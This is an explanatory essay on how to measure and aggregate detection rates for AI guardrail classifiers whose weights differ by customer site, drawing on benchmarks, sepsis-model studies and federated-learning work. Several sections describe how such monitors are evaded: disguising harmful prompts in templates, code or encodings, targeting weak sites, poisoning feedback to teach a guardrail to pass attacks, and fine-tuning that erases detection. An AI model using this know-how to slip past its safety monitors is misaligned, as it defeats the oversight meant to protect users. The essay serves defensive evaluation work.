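# Measuring detection rates when every deployment of a safety monitor has different weights

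## Guardrail classifiers and how each site comes to have its own

A guardrail classifier, or guardrail for short, is a machine-learning model that labels the prompts going into an AI system, or the responses coming out, as allowed or disallowed. It runs alongside the chatbot or agent, and its labels determine what the system blocks. Vendors test a guardrail before they ship it, and the score they publish applies to that version. Several vendors now let customers retrain the guardrail on their own examples, which produces a different model from the one tested. If every customer does this, the tested model may no longer run anywhere, and anyone who wants to measure how much harm the product catches across all its customers has no single model to examine.

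A site is one customer's deployment, with its own traffic, feedback and copy of the guardrail. A fleet is all the sites whose copies descend from one vendor's guardrail. The base guardrail is the version the vendor tested and shipped. A site variant is a site's copy at a given time, after any local learning.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ran with the chipmaker NVIDIA, includes a sample safety policy with examples. Under that policy, "How do I build a pipe bomb?" is unsafe and a guardrail should block it, while "What were the deadliest terrorist attacks in history?" is safe and should go through to the main model. Both questions are about violence, but only the first is a request for help committing it. Some products also screen the response, because an innocent-looking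 request can still produce a harmful answer.

A guardrail's label usually comes from a numerical score. *Luna-2* (Goel, Dsouza and colleagues, 2026) turns a small language model into a guardrail by asking it a yes-or-no question and restricting its answer to "true" or "false". The model assigns raw values, s_true and s_false, to the two words, and the score is exp(s_true) / (exp(s_true) + exp(s_false)), which lies between 0 and 1. The operator picks a threshold, and the system flags every item that scores above it.

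Suppose 1,000 requests arrive, of which 100 are truly harmful. The counts below are invented, and show one guardrail at two thresholds.

| Threshold | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 27 | 873 | 80% | 3% |
| 0.3 | 92 | 8 | 90 | 810 | 92% | 10% |

The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of harmful items that the guardrail flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both.

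Vendors often publish a third figure, F1, which is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and precision, the share of flagged items that really are harmful. It equals 2H / (2H + E), where H is the number of harmful items flagged and E is the number of errors, counting both missed harmful items and flagged harmless ones. In the table, F1 falls from 77% at the higher threshold to 65% at the lower one, even though detection improves. F1 also depends on how much of the traffic is harmful. If the guardrail in the upper row received 10 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones, and its two error rates stayed the same, its F1 would drop to 33%. A high F1 can also hide a high rate of false alarms. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a commercial guardrail from the security company Sangfor, tested on prompts that wrap a request in role-play, scored an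 F1 of 84% while flagging 67% of the harmless items.

### From a local threshold to a retrained model

General-purpose guardrails perform unevenly across fields. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 of them on items from eight domains. Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught 76% of the violating items in cybersecurity, 61% in finance and 23% in education. A bank and a school that install it unmodified get quite different protection, and both have a reason to adjust it.

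The smallest adjustment a site can make is to set its own threshold. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sorts each prompt into one of four confidence levels per category of harm and lets the customer choose the strength of the filter. Comet's *Custom guardrail*, a reference page for the company's Opik software, lists a default threshold of 0.5, which any customer can override. A new threshold changes the detection rate but leaves the weights as the vendor tested them, so anyone with the scores from the original test can calculate the new rate by recounting the flags.

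Giving a site its own written policy also doesn't change the weights. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that takes two inputs, a policy in plain language and the item to classify under it. A gaming forum can have it flag talk of cheating, while a review site can have it flag fake reviews. Webb's *Case Study* (2026) describes a similar guardrail at Ada, which builds customer-service agents. The guardrail checks each action an agent proposes against the customer's own operating procedure. Written policies do complicate measurement, because two sites' policies may differ on what counts as harmful, and flagging the same item can then be a correct catch at one site and a false positive at the other.

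OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still beat this approach. Training changes the model's weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that turn an input into a score. Fine-tuning starts from a model's existing weights and continues training on new labelled examples, adjusting the weights in small steps to reduce the error on those examples.

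An adapter achieves much of the same effect by training far fewer weights. The trainer freezes the base weights and trains only a small added set. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), replaces a frozen weight matrix W with W + (α/r)BA, where B and A are two thin matrices, r is the inner dimension they share and α is a fixed scaling factor. If W has 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, it holds 4 million weights. With r at 16, as in Luna-2, B and A together hold 64,000. Goel and colleagues put a whole adapter at about 3% of the size of its base, and they can load hundreds onto one graphics processor, so it is practical to give each customer one. Training an adapter also takes little data. In a tutorial from Google, a hate-speech classifier built this way reached an F1 of 80% from 200 examples and about 84% from 800.

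The 3% figure measures only storage. Every input runs through the sum of the frozen and added weights, so a small adapter can change a large share of the decisions, and fine-tuning on one subject can damage detection on another. An advantage of adapters is that removing one restores the base guardrail exactly as tested.

Full retraining adjusts every weight, so it leaves no separate part that can be removed. For each new threat, Sangfor fully retrains a fresh copy of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on all the data it has kept from earlier rounds, and the result replaces the previous version in its main product line. Its guardrail therefore changes over time, but customers don't each get a different model. Microsoft's models do differ by customer, because its content-safety service trains a new one for each category a customer defines, using between 50 and 5,000 examples of what the customer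 wants to catch.

### The feedback loop

The training examples can come from a file compiled once or from the guardrail's own mistakes, in which case the site variant keeps changing. For example, a bank's guardrail might enforce a rule against personalized financial advice. A customer asks what security protections the bank offers, and the guardrail blocks the question. The system logs the request and the verdict. A reviewer at the bank marks the block as a false positive, which turns the request into an example labelled harmless. Whoever is responsible for the policy decides whether to apply the label. Once enough labels have built up, the service retrains the guardrail on them and deploys the new weights. The next day's customers use a different model, and reviewers can dispute its mistakes in turn, producing labels for the next retraining.

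Dynamo AI's product DynamoGuard follows roughly this procedure, according to its product manager (Fozdar, 2025, *DynamoGuard's Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF) Guardrail Improvement*). Fozdar also gives the company's own account of one finance case. Six guardrail models together began with an F1 of 81% and a false-positive rate of 4.04% on a sample of real traffic. The customer uploaded more than 300 feedback examples, and retraining brought the figures to 84% and 1.95%. Another 250 or more examples brought them to 92.5% and 1.50%.

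The post gives neither the detection rate nor the share of the sample that broke the policy, which is needed to calculate it. If the company scored the six models on pooled counts, the detection rate is F(1 + kf) / (2 − F), where F is the F1 score, f is the false-positive rate and k is the number of harmless items per harmful one. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, detection rose from 71% to 74% in the first round and to 87% in the second. With nine harmless items for every harmful one, which is closer to what one would expect of a bank's chatbot, it *fell* from 93% to 85% in the first round before rising to 98%. The published numbers fit both cases, so they don't establish whether detection rose or fell in the first round. The drop in false positives is good evidence that retraining fixed the customer's main complaint, which was about blocked questions.

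Users' labels are also worse training data than a curated set. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system from Google researchers, points out that users report only a few of the failures they meet, disagree with one another, and sometimes report a preference as a safety problem. What the guardrail learns from these reports depends on the update rule, the procedure that turns a site's feedback into new weights, including any data filters and pre-release checks. Some products have no update rule. Future AGI's help page *Guardrail fires on the wrong requests* warns that "Feedback is a record, not a control," so disputing a decision there does not change the model.

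### How far updating is automatic

Products on sale in 2026 mostly retrain in batches, when a person asks them to. In Comet's *Custom models*, the customer uploads labelled examples, and the service trains a guardrail, measures its accuracy on examples held back from training, and starts serving it. The customer must explicitly request an overwrite to replace that guardrail under the same name. Comet lets customers use a weak model, and with fewer than 30 examples it trains one without measuring its accuracy.

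Splunk, which offers the Luna models on its monitoring platform, is stricter. It requires at least 300 human-labelled rows, with at least 100 in each class, and a registered model can't be changed without a new training run. Even so, 100 harmful items is a small test. If a guardrail flags 90 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 83% to 94%. Galileo, the company behind Luna, describes a version of the process in which the customer labels 300 examples, software expands them to a training set of 3,000, and the training runs on the customer's own processors with no data leaving the premises. This keeps the customer's data private, but it also means the vendor has never seen the training or test data for some of the guardrails in its fleet.

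A product with "adaptive" in its name does not necessarily update its weights. Promptfoo's *Adaptive Guardrails* writes new filtering policies from the results of simulated attacks on the customer's application, but it does not change the weights, and it regenerates the policies only when someone triggers it.

Sangfor's pipeline is the most automated. Staff confirm that a new threat is real and collect at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. Software agents then generate about 4,000 training examples, discard the bad ones, retrain the guardrail and test it. The new version qualifies for release if its F1 reaches 95% on the new threat and falls by no more than five points on any earlier one; otherwise the agents train it further or start again with new data. The cycle takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 for the manual process, and between April and June 2026 it dealt with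 14 of 15 new threats without further help. Ming and colleagues deliberately kept the human confirmation step, because an attacker who can slip false examples into the loop can teach the guardrail to let attacks through. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), an account of another guardrail in production, describes a comparable human check at the end of the process, when colleagues review each new version as a configuration change before it goes live.

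### Where these systems sit within continual learning

Continual learning is learning that continues after a system's release. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues sort it by where the system keeps what it has learned. With in-context learning, earlier turns of a conversation affect later answers only until the session ends. Storage-based learning writes to an external memory that persists across sessions while the weights stay fixed. Parameter-based learning changes the weights.

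LiSA turns users' reports into short written rules, stores them, and shows the relevant ones to a model whose weights never change. To avoid trusting a rule too soon, it counts the cases that supported the rule, s, and those that contradicted it, c, and uses a low quantile of the distribution Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) as its confidence in the rule. At the 10% quantile, a rule with one case in its favour and none against gets 0.32, and a rule with twenty in its favour and none against gets 0.90. LiSA does not use broad rules whose confidence is below a set threshold. Two sites running LiSA would have identical weights but, with different stored rules, could give opposite verdicts on the same request. Checking that a site's weights match the vendor's release therefore does not establish that the site is running the guardrail that was tested.

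Guardrails with retrained adapters or weights belong to the parameter level, but fit only loosely. Pacchiardi and colleagues have in mind systems that adapt continuously and on their own, and they exclude one-off fine-tuning by a user and new versions from the provider. A guardrail that a bank retrains every month, after somebody has approved the labels, falls between continuous adaptation and one-off fine-tuning. It learns from its own deployment, and its next version depends on what happened at that bank, which is why they argue for testing the path a system may take as well as its state at release. Its weights don't change between retrainings, so an evaluator with access can test it then like any other model. The difficulty is the number of models to test, since a fleet of 200 sites that each retrain once a month goes through 2,400 site variants in a year.

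## What a fleet-wide detection rate could mean

If an evaluator could test each of those variants perfectly, the result would be a list of detection rates, one per site. Someone would still have to reduce that list to the single figure that a vendor advertises or an auditor signs. There are at least five reasonable ways to do this, and they can give very different figures for the same list.

### Five figures from one list

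Let n be the number of sites, h_i the number of truly harmful items that arrive at site i, and d_i the detection rate there. Suppose a fleet has 100 sites. One site, which belongs to a large customer, receives half of the harmful items and has a detection rate of 98%. The other 99 sites share the rest equally. The detection rate is 95% at 89 of them and 40% at the other 10.

| Quantity | Formula | Value in this fleet |
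|---|---|---|
| Average weighted by harmful traffic | Σ h_i d_i / Σ h_i | 93.7% |
| Plain average over sites | Σ d_i / n | 89.5% |
| Share of sites at or above a floor f | (number of sites with d_i ≥ f) / n | 90% of sites, for a floor of 90% |
| Worst site | min d_i | 40% |
| Expected rate at a new site | E[d_new], over the customers who might join | 89.4%, if they resemble the 99 smaller sites |

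The weighted average is the chance that the fleet flags a harmful item picked at random from all its traffic. Out of 100,000 harmful items, this fleet misses about 6,300. Almost half of the misses happen at the ten weak sites, which receive only 5% of the harmful traffic.

The plain average counts every site once, whatever its size. The gap between the two averages equals the covariance of h_i and d_i divided by the mean of h_i, so they agree whenever a site's size is uncorrelated with its detection rate. Statisticians face the same choice in trials that assign treatments to whole hospitals or villages. *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* (2023) uses the term "informative cluster size" for the case where size and outcome are related. *Saturation in G* (2026) writes both averages as one formula in which a cluster's weight is either its size or 1. The right weight depends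 on whether the question is about the average person or the average hospital. Size is probably informative in a guardrail fleet, since a big customer collects more feedback and can afford more reviewers.

The choice can matter a lot with real data. In *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*, van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014) tested a model that predicts death after brain injury on 2,081 patients at 35 European centers. For each center, they took pairs of patients with different outcomes and calculated how often the model had assigned the higher risk to the patient who did worse. A coin flip would score 0.5. The average over centers was 0.75 when they were weighted equally and 0.84 when they were weighted by the statistical precision of their results. Weighting by precision makes sense if all the centers share one true value, but these centers clearly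 didn't.

The share of sites above a floor is easy to explain to a customer, but it is sensitive to the choice of floor. In the invented fleet, raising the floor from 90% to 96% cuts the number of sites above it from 90 to one. The share also does not show how far the failing sites fall below the floor.

The new-site figure has been studied in federated learning, where many clients train a shared model without pooling their data. *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?* (2021) defines the "participation gap" as the difference in expected performance between clients that took part in training and clients that didn't, and found significant gaps in six datasets. An average is a poor forecast for any one new site. In the invented fleet, the average is 89.4%, but about nine in ten new sites get 95% and the rest get 40%. The brain-injury model had a mean of 0.77 once van Klaveren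 and colleagues allowed for real differences between centers, but their 95% prediction interval for an unspecified center ran from 0.60 to 0.95. A guardrail vendor also has to state how long the new site has been running, because a site starts with the base guardrail and the effects of local learning come later.

All five figures also need a date, because d_i can change whenever site i retrains. A snapshot uses the rates on one day. Over a period, the weighted average becomes Σ h_i(t) d_i(t) / Σ h_i(t), with both sums running over sites and days. The worst-site figure becomes the lowest rate that any site reached on any day. For a floor, the vendor must say whether a site passes if its average over the period is above the floor or only if it never drops below the floor. Suppose that each month a different ten small sites fall to 40% and then recover. Every monthly snapshot has 90 sites above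 the floor, but after nine months only 10 sites have stayed above it the whole time.

### Who needs which figure

A vendor that wants to know how much harm gets through its product in total needs the weighted average, but one large customer can dominate it. If the large customer in the example left, the average would drop from 93.7% to 89.4% even if no guardrail changed.

An existing customer needs its own d_i, and no fleet-wide figure can replace it. A prospective customer has no d_i yet, so it needs the expected rate at a new site and a measure of spread. That measure could be the share of sites above a floor, or the gap between the plain average and the worst site, which *When More Parameters Hurt* (2026) reports for federated classifiers. In the example, that gap is 49.5 points.

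Which detection rate matters against an attacker depends on whether the attacker can choose the site. A thief who wants to trick one bank's agent has to get past that bank's guardrail, so that bank's rate matters. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon can use any chatbot that will give them, so the worst site's rate matters. *Agnostic Federated Learning* (Mohri, Sivek and Suresh, 2019) trains a shared model to do well on any mixture of its clients' data, and a detection rate could similarly be promised for any mixture of sites. The average rate over a mixture is lowest when all the weight is on the worst site, so promising a rate for every mixture is the same as promising it for that site.

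An attacker who doesn't know which sites are weak can try five of the 100 at random and have a 42% chance of hitting at least one of the ten weak ones. If only a fifth of all harmful traffic shifted from the large site to the weak ones, the weighted average detection rate would fall from 93.7% to 82.1%. Even the 40% detection rate at the weak sites may be optimistic, because it applies to the harmful items that now arrive there, and an attacker chooses the items as well as the site.

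### Separating weights from traffic

When two sites have different detection rates, the cause may be their guardrails or the requests they receive. A fleet of hospital models shows how hard it can be to tell which. Epic, a medical-records software company, sells a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Version 2 lets each customer tune the weights on its own past patients, and Epic reported that 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed four health systems that had each tuned it. AUROC, the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four systems.

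Each system ran only its own variant on its own patients, so those results alone can't separate the effect of local tuning from that of differences in patients and record-keeping. But the systems also kept version 1 running silently in the background, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes version 1 as a model with static coefficients. Its AUROC on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the systems. Differences in patients and record-keeping were therefore enough to produce a spread of 0.19 without local learning. Version 2 had a narrower spread, which might mean that tuning reduced the differences between sites, but it is also a different kind of model with different inputs, so this evidence can't show that tuning was the cause.

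A crossed design settles the matter by running both guardrails on both kinds of test. The common test set has the same labelled items for every site, and the local test set comes from one site's own traffic. These rates for a single site are invented:

| | Common test set | Local test set |
|---|---|---|
| Base guardrail | 92% | 70% |
| Site variant | 85% | 90% |

The vendor's published score of 92% is close to the 90% the site actually gets, but only by luck. The site's traffic is much harder than the common set, which lowers the base guardrail's score by 22 points to 70%, and local learning raises it by 20 points to 90%. On the common set, the same learning lowers the score by 7 points to 85%, so the effect of local learning depends on the test. A customer worried about its usual traffic should use the 90%. For an attack of a kind the site has never seen, the 85% is probably the better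 guide, provided the common set includes such attacks.

The evaluator can isolate differences due to weights by comparing the sites' variants on the common set, and differences due to traffic by comparing the base guardrail's results across local sets. If each variant runs at its live threshold, one with a lower threshold will seem to have better weights, so the evaluator should also compare variants at thresholds that give them all the same false-positive rate.

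The traffic effect can have two sources. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) splits a drop in a fixed model's performance into the part caused by a change in the inputs and the part caused by a change in how labels relate to inputs. For a guardrail, a site may receive a larger share of role-play prompts than the common set contains, or its reviewers may label the same prompts differently.

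For 100 sites the design takes 301 test runs: one of the base guardrail on the common set, and 100 for each of the other three cells. Software for a larger version already exists. NVFlare's *Cross Site Model Evaluation / Federated Evaluation* describes a workflow that sends every client's model to every other client, tests it there without moving the data, and collects the results in an all-to-all matrix. It also tests the shared global model at every client. With 100 sites the matrix has 10,000 cells, but it can show whether a site's low score comes from a variant that does badly everywhere or from traffic on which every variant does badly. An easier substitute for local data is to filter the common set for each site, as *When More Parameters Hurt* does by keeping only the classes that appear in a client's training data. This captures the site's mix of topics but misses the way its users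 write.

### Pooling verdicts and pooling scores

A vendor can safely add up verdicts from different sites. If each site applies its own threshold, dividing all the harmful items flagged by all the harmful items received gives exactly the weighted average of the sites' detection rates. Problems arise when the vendor merges the raw scores and draws one curve from them, much as the organizers of spam-filter trials once did with a merged "pseudo-corpus".

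The usual curve is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC), which plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves, and AUROC is the area under it. Suppose two sites are equally busy. At one, harmless items score below 0.3, harmful items score between 0.4 and 0.5, and the threshold is 0.35. At the other, harmless items score between 0.6 and 0.7, harmful items score above 0.8, and the threshold is 0.75. Each guardrail flags every harmful item at its site and no harmless ones. After pooling, a threshold of 0.35 catches all the harmful items but also flags half of the harmless ones, while a threshold of 0.75 flags no harmless items but misses half of the harmful ones. The AUROC is 1 at each site but 0.75 after pooling, because the pooled figure also compares harmful items at one site with harmless items at the other, which has no bearing on how well either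 guardrail works at its own site.

The problem gets worse as the fleet grows. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) constructs a score that is perfect within every group but depends mostly on which group an item belongs to. Its pooled AUROC is 1/2 + (1/2)Σq_i², where q_i is group i's share of the items. With 100 equal groups that is 0.505, barely better than chance. The paper also compares 35 ways of scoring a language model's uncertainty, using real data from four sets of questions. In 66 of the comparisons on held-out data, one method beat another on every set separately but lost to it on some mixture of the four. Aligning the distribution of each method's scores across the sets removed all 66 reversals.

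The same score means different things at sites that tune their own weights. On a scale from 0 to 100, Wong and colleagues needed a threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

Hogan and Adams (2023), in *On Averaging ROC Curves*, argue that the method of averaging should match the way the classifiers will operate. If every site will use one fixed threshold, the analyst should average the sites' detection and false-positive rates at each threshold. If each site sets its own, the analyst can pick a false-positive rate and average the sites' detection rates at that rate. They simulated 100 datasets and shifted all the scores in each dataset by a random amount. The average at fixed false-positive rates stayed about the same, while the average at fixed thresholds changed. For guardrails already in use, reporting each site's detection and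 false-positive rates at its live threshold is simpler than averaging curves. *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) similarly recommends comparing groups at the decisions people actually make, because AUROCs from groups with different score distributions give weight to different cutoffs.

A more radical objection is that averaging different models is meaningless. *Systematic reviews of medical machine learning* argues that separately trained classifiers have no underlying "true AUC" for a pooled figure to estimate, and that pooled sensitivity has similar problems. This is a good reason not to treat 93.7% as an estimate of how good "the guardrail" is. But the weighted average is still a valid description of the fleet, because the share of harmful items that 100 different guardrails caught last month is a well-defined number whether or not the guardrails have anything in common.

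### When sites define harm differently

A fleet-wide detection rate is well defined only if "harmful" is. The same guardrail can score very differently on the same items under different policies. The Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guardrail with three labels: safe, controversial and unsafe. The operator decides whether controversial items count as unsafe. When they do, the 4-billion-parameter version has an F1 of 90.8% on Aegis, a benchmark with a strict policy, and 68.3% on OpenAI's more permissive moderation benchmark. When they count as safe, the figures are 76.3% and 80.7%, so neither setting is better on both benchmarks.

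Even professional definitions of the same disease can disagree this much. Dutta and colleagues evaluated a single locally trained sepsis model on 198,494 hospital visits under three established definitions of sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.89 under the definition that counted 5,832 cases, 0.85 under the one that counted 3,881, and highest, at 0.94, under the one that counted the fewest, 2,366.

A site can raise its detection rate by narrowing its policy. If its guardrail catches 80 of 100 harmful items, and the site then decides that 15 of the 20 it missed were acceptable, the rate becomes 80 out of 85, or 94%, with no change in what the guardrail blocks. The site may have good reasons for the decision, but an average over sites with different policies mixes such decisions with real improvements in detection.

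A vendor could instead label everything under one policy, which makes the rates comparable but penalizes sites for choices they made deliberately. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a report on a guardrail against prompt injection and jailbreaks, says that its categories encode one deployment policy and advises operators with a different one to relabel and retune. The most useful compromise is probably to report one fleet-wide rate on a core of items that every site's policy forbids, such as the pipe-bomb request, and a separate rate for each site under its own rules. The core rate can support a claim about the fleet, while the site rates measure how well each guardrail follows its customer's wishes. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) treats the policy as a variable in the test, training an image guardrail under one policy and testing it under others that were not used in training.

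### Why the release score does not carry over

Vendors already have a number, the score of the base guardrail at release, and it would be convenient if that number still applied. The argument that it doesn't has three premises:

1. The weights that the vendor tested no longer run at any site.
2. A detection rate depends on the weights, the threshold and the traffic.
3. Nothing limits how far local updates can move a guardrail's detection rate.

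If all three hold, the release score alone isn't enough evidence for a claim about the current detection rate of any site or of the fleet. Every guardrail in the fleet might have improved since release, but the vendor couldn't know that from the score.

The premise about the weights is often false as stated. Some customers never send feedback, so their sites still run the base guardrail, and the vendor can count them. A site with an adapter also runs the tested weights, but only as one component of the deployed version. *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for measuring how fine-tuning weakens the safety of chat models, likewise places the drift in the deployed version and reports that fine-tuning on harmless medical or legal text can be enough to cause it.

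Detection depends on traffic, but a critic can say that the dependence is weak in practice if the release test is broad enough. Results from the Epic models offer some support. The company's own tests of version 2 at three sites gave AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.86, and none of the four systems that Wong and colleagues studied fell much below that range. Traffic can also be steady over time. Dutta and colleagues kept their weights fixed, checked performance every week for more than five months, and detected no drift.

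*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, however, found that Epic's models had lower and much more variable AUROCs in independent studies than in the company's own reports. Kang and colleagues tested guardrail models on content governed by Instagram's policies and found an average F1 of 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. A site that mostly faces impersonators therefore can't rely on an average over both categories. The sepsis thresholds were also so far apart that a stable AUROC wouldn't imply a stable detection rate.

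The premise about unlimited updates is the most open to challenge, because fine-tuning on a few hundred examples usually makes only small changes to the weights. But small changes to the weights do not guarantee small changes in behavior. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning raised a chat model's rate of unsafe answers in Korean, as measured by a guardrail, by 14.1 points. Random weight changes of the same size had no detectable effect, so the direction of an update matters, and its size alone is a poor guide to behavior. A quarter of the fine-tuning update still raised the Korean rate by 4 points with no detectable fall in the model's score on its main task, so a vendor that checked only that score would have approved the update. These results are for a chat model, and a guardrail might be more or less fragile.

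A better objection is that some update rules do have limits. Sangfor's, for example, caps how far F1 may fall on earlier threats. The premise is false where such a check works. But F1 can hold steady while detection falls, and a check against only the previous version would let small losses accumulate.

A vendor that accepts the argument has three ways to make a justified claim. It can test a random sample of sites, which works for the averages and for the share above a floor, but a sample of 20 from 100 would miss the worst site four times in five. It can score every site, which gives all of the current figures but requires access to each site's guardrail and, for the local rates, to labelled traffic that the customer may not want to share. Or it can test and limit the update rule, so that no variant loses more than a fixed number of points on the common set. The vendor could then keep using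 its release score, with a margin subtracted. This limit covers only the weights, so the vendor would still have to measure how the guardrail performs on each site's traffic.

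## How local feedback changes what a guardrail detects

If a vendor forbade local retraining to protect its release score, every site would run the tested weights, and sites would differ only in their thresholds and traffic. A change in traffic can still ruin a guardrail's detection rate, which is one reason customers ask to retrain.

### Frozen guardrails lose detection too

Zhang and Ren (2025), in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, describe a self-harm detector developed at IBM. They trained it on Reddit posts, counting posts from a forum about suicide as self-harm and posts from a forum for teenagers as harmless. On held-out posts, it caught 96% of the self-harm items and flagged 1.8% of the rest. They then ran it on 20,000 entries from a language model's logs, where it caught 36% of the self-harm items.

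The published percentages are consistent with 89 self-harm items in those logs. The detector flagged 32 of them, along with 74 harmless entries. Its accuracy was 99.35%, higher than the 97% it scored on Reddit, but a detector that flagged nothing would have scored 99.56%.

Zhang and Ren had two explanations for the drop. Language models write differently from people, and their users raise far more topics than appear in two Reddit forums. To test the effect of style, they ran the Reddit test posts through a paraphrasing model, and detection fell from 96% to 70%. At least one paraphrase dropped whole sentences, so some of that loss may come from missing content. To test the effect of topics, they ran the detector on the logs, had people check what it flagged, and retrained it with the confirmed false alarms as a third, "neutral" class. Detection on the logs rose to 93%, and the false-positive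 rate fell from 0.37% to 0.09%. *OneShield* (2025), which describes the wider system that runs the detector, adds that the new training data also included some correctly flagged log entries. Zhang and Ren don't say whether they kept the training logs apart from the test logs, so the 93% may be too high.

Their study shows a mismatch between training data and real traffic, but it doesn't follow the traffic over time, and attackers change their methods. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) disguised each of 100 harmful prompts in three ways. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard flagged 72% of the originals, 50% of the versions in a misleading template, 20% of those hidden in code and 12% of those in an encoded format.

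Retraining can make a guardrail much more accurate. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026), fine-tuning Llama Guard 2 raised its accuracy at classifying items as safe or unsafe from 68% to 88%.

### How new training erases old skills

A guardrail that learns from local feedback may get worse at what it could already do. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes catastrophic forgetting, in which learning new tasks makes a model less proficient at old ones.

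An invented guardrail with one weight per word shows how this happens. It adds up the weights of the words in a request and flags any total above 1. The word "kill" has a weight of 1.2 and every other word has 0. The guardrail correctly flags "kill my neighbor", but it also wrongly flags "kill a Python process", which only means stopping a computer program. A user disputes the second flag, and the site retrains on the dispute. Training lowers the weights of the main words in the disputed request by 0.3 each, so "kill" drops to 0.9 and "Python" and "process" drop to −0.3. The request about Python now scores 0.3 and passes. But "kill my neighbor" now scores 0.9 and passes too, because both requests depend on the weight for "kill".

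Real guardrails have billions of weights, but the logic is the same. A gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, that gives the change in error for a small change in that weight. Let g_new be the gradient on the new examples and g_old the gradient on the old ones. A training step of size η subtracts η·g_new from the weights, and for a small step the error on the old examples changes by about

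−η (g_old · g_new),

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If both sets of examples call for similar changes, the product is positive and the guardrail improves on the old examples as well. If they call for opposite changes, the product is negative and the old error grows. The training step uses only g_new, so it goes ahead in either case.

The simplest remedy is to mix old examples into the new training data. If the site had also trained on "kill my neighbor" with the label "harmful", the weight of "neighbor" would have risen to make up for the lower weight of "kill". Sangfor does this when it retrains on all the data it has kept from earlier rounds. But a customer who retrains locally may not have the vendor's data. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) divides the defenses for that situation into those that update only some of the weights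 and those that penalize changes to the important ones. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* proposes an extreme form of the partial update. It trains a separate expert model for each new threat, freezes the existing experts, and updates only the router that sends requests to them.

A model can keep old skills while learning new ones, even when both share weights. *BabelSafe* (2026) describes a guardrail that takes the relevant written rules as input along with each item. After training on a second batch of rules, it still caught 99% of the benchmark's basic harmful queries under the first batch, so its detection rate fell by at most one percentage point. It caught about half of harmful responses under each batch, but without a figure from before the update, we can't tell whether the rate under the first batch had fallen.

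### Three guardrails after harmless fine-tuning

Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) report the most alarming results for guardrails in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*. They fine-tuned three published guardrails on 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions with helpful answers, using a small adapter for each. They gave each guardrail 20 harmful prompts and searched its output for refusal phrases. The table converts their percentages into counts. It also includes results for a training method meant to prevent the damage, and a measure of how far each model's internal activity moved.

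| | Granite Guardian (2B) | Llama Guard 3 (8B) | WildGuard (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals before fine-tuning | 17 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Refusals after fine-tuning | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Refusals after protected fine-tuning | 15 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Drift after fine-tuning | 48.64 | 45.99 | 17.21 |
| Drift after protected fine-tuning | 30.44 | 38.00 | 17.17 |

IBM's Granite Guardian went from refusing 85% of the prompts to refusing none. WildGuard was also given a larger test on four public benchmarks, where the share of successful attacks rose from 9.2% to 17.1%. Those percentages are consistent with an increase from 36 to 67 successes in 392 attempts.

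The refusal counts are a poor measure of detection. Llama Guard normally answers with the word "safe" or "unsafe" and a category code, so a search for polite refusals will miss most of its correct verdicts. The unmodified model scored only 5% on this keyword search, and 18 of its 20 outputs counted as neither refusing nor complying. Yang and colleagues counted labels instead and got 72% from a Llama Guard of the same size on plain harmful prompts. The keyword search would also imply that harmless fine-tuning tripled Llama Guard's refusals.

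The training data also differed from what a site's feedback loop would produce, because Alpaca pairs each request with a helpful answer instead of a label. Fine-tuning on Alpaca therefore teaches a guardrail to write answers instead of verdicts, which could break its output format even if it could still recognize harm. Granite Guardian's results may also reflect a broken training run rather than typical forgetting. After fine-tuning, four separate measures of its internal activity were all exactly 0.00, and a numerical failure that wiped out the model's activity would produce the same zeros.

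WildGuard's benchmark results are more convincing because they cover many more prompts and worsened on all four benchmarks. But a second model judged whether each attack succeeded, so the test appears to measure WildGuard's replies rather than its labels for the prompts.

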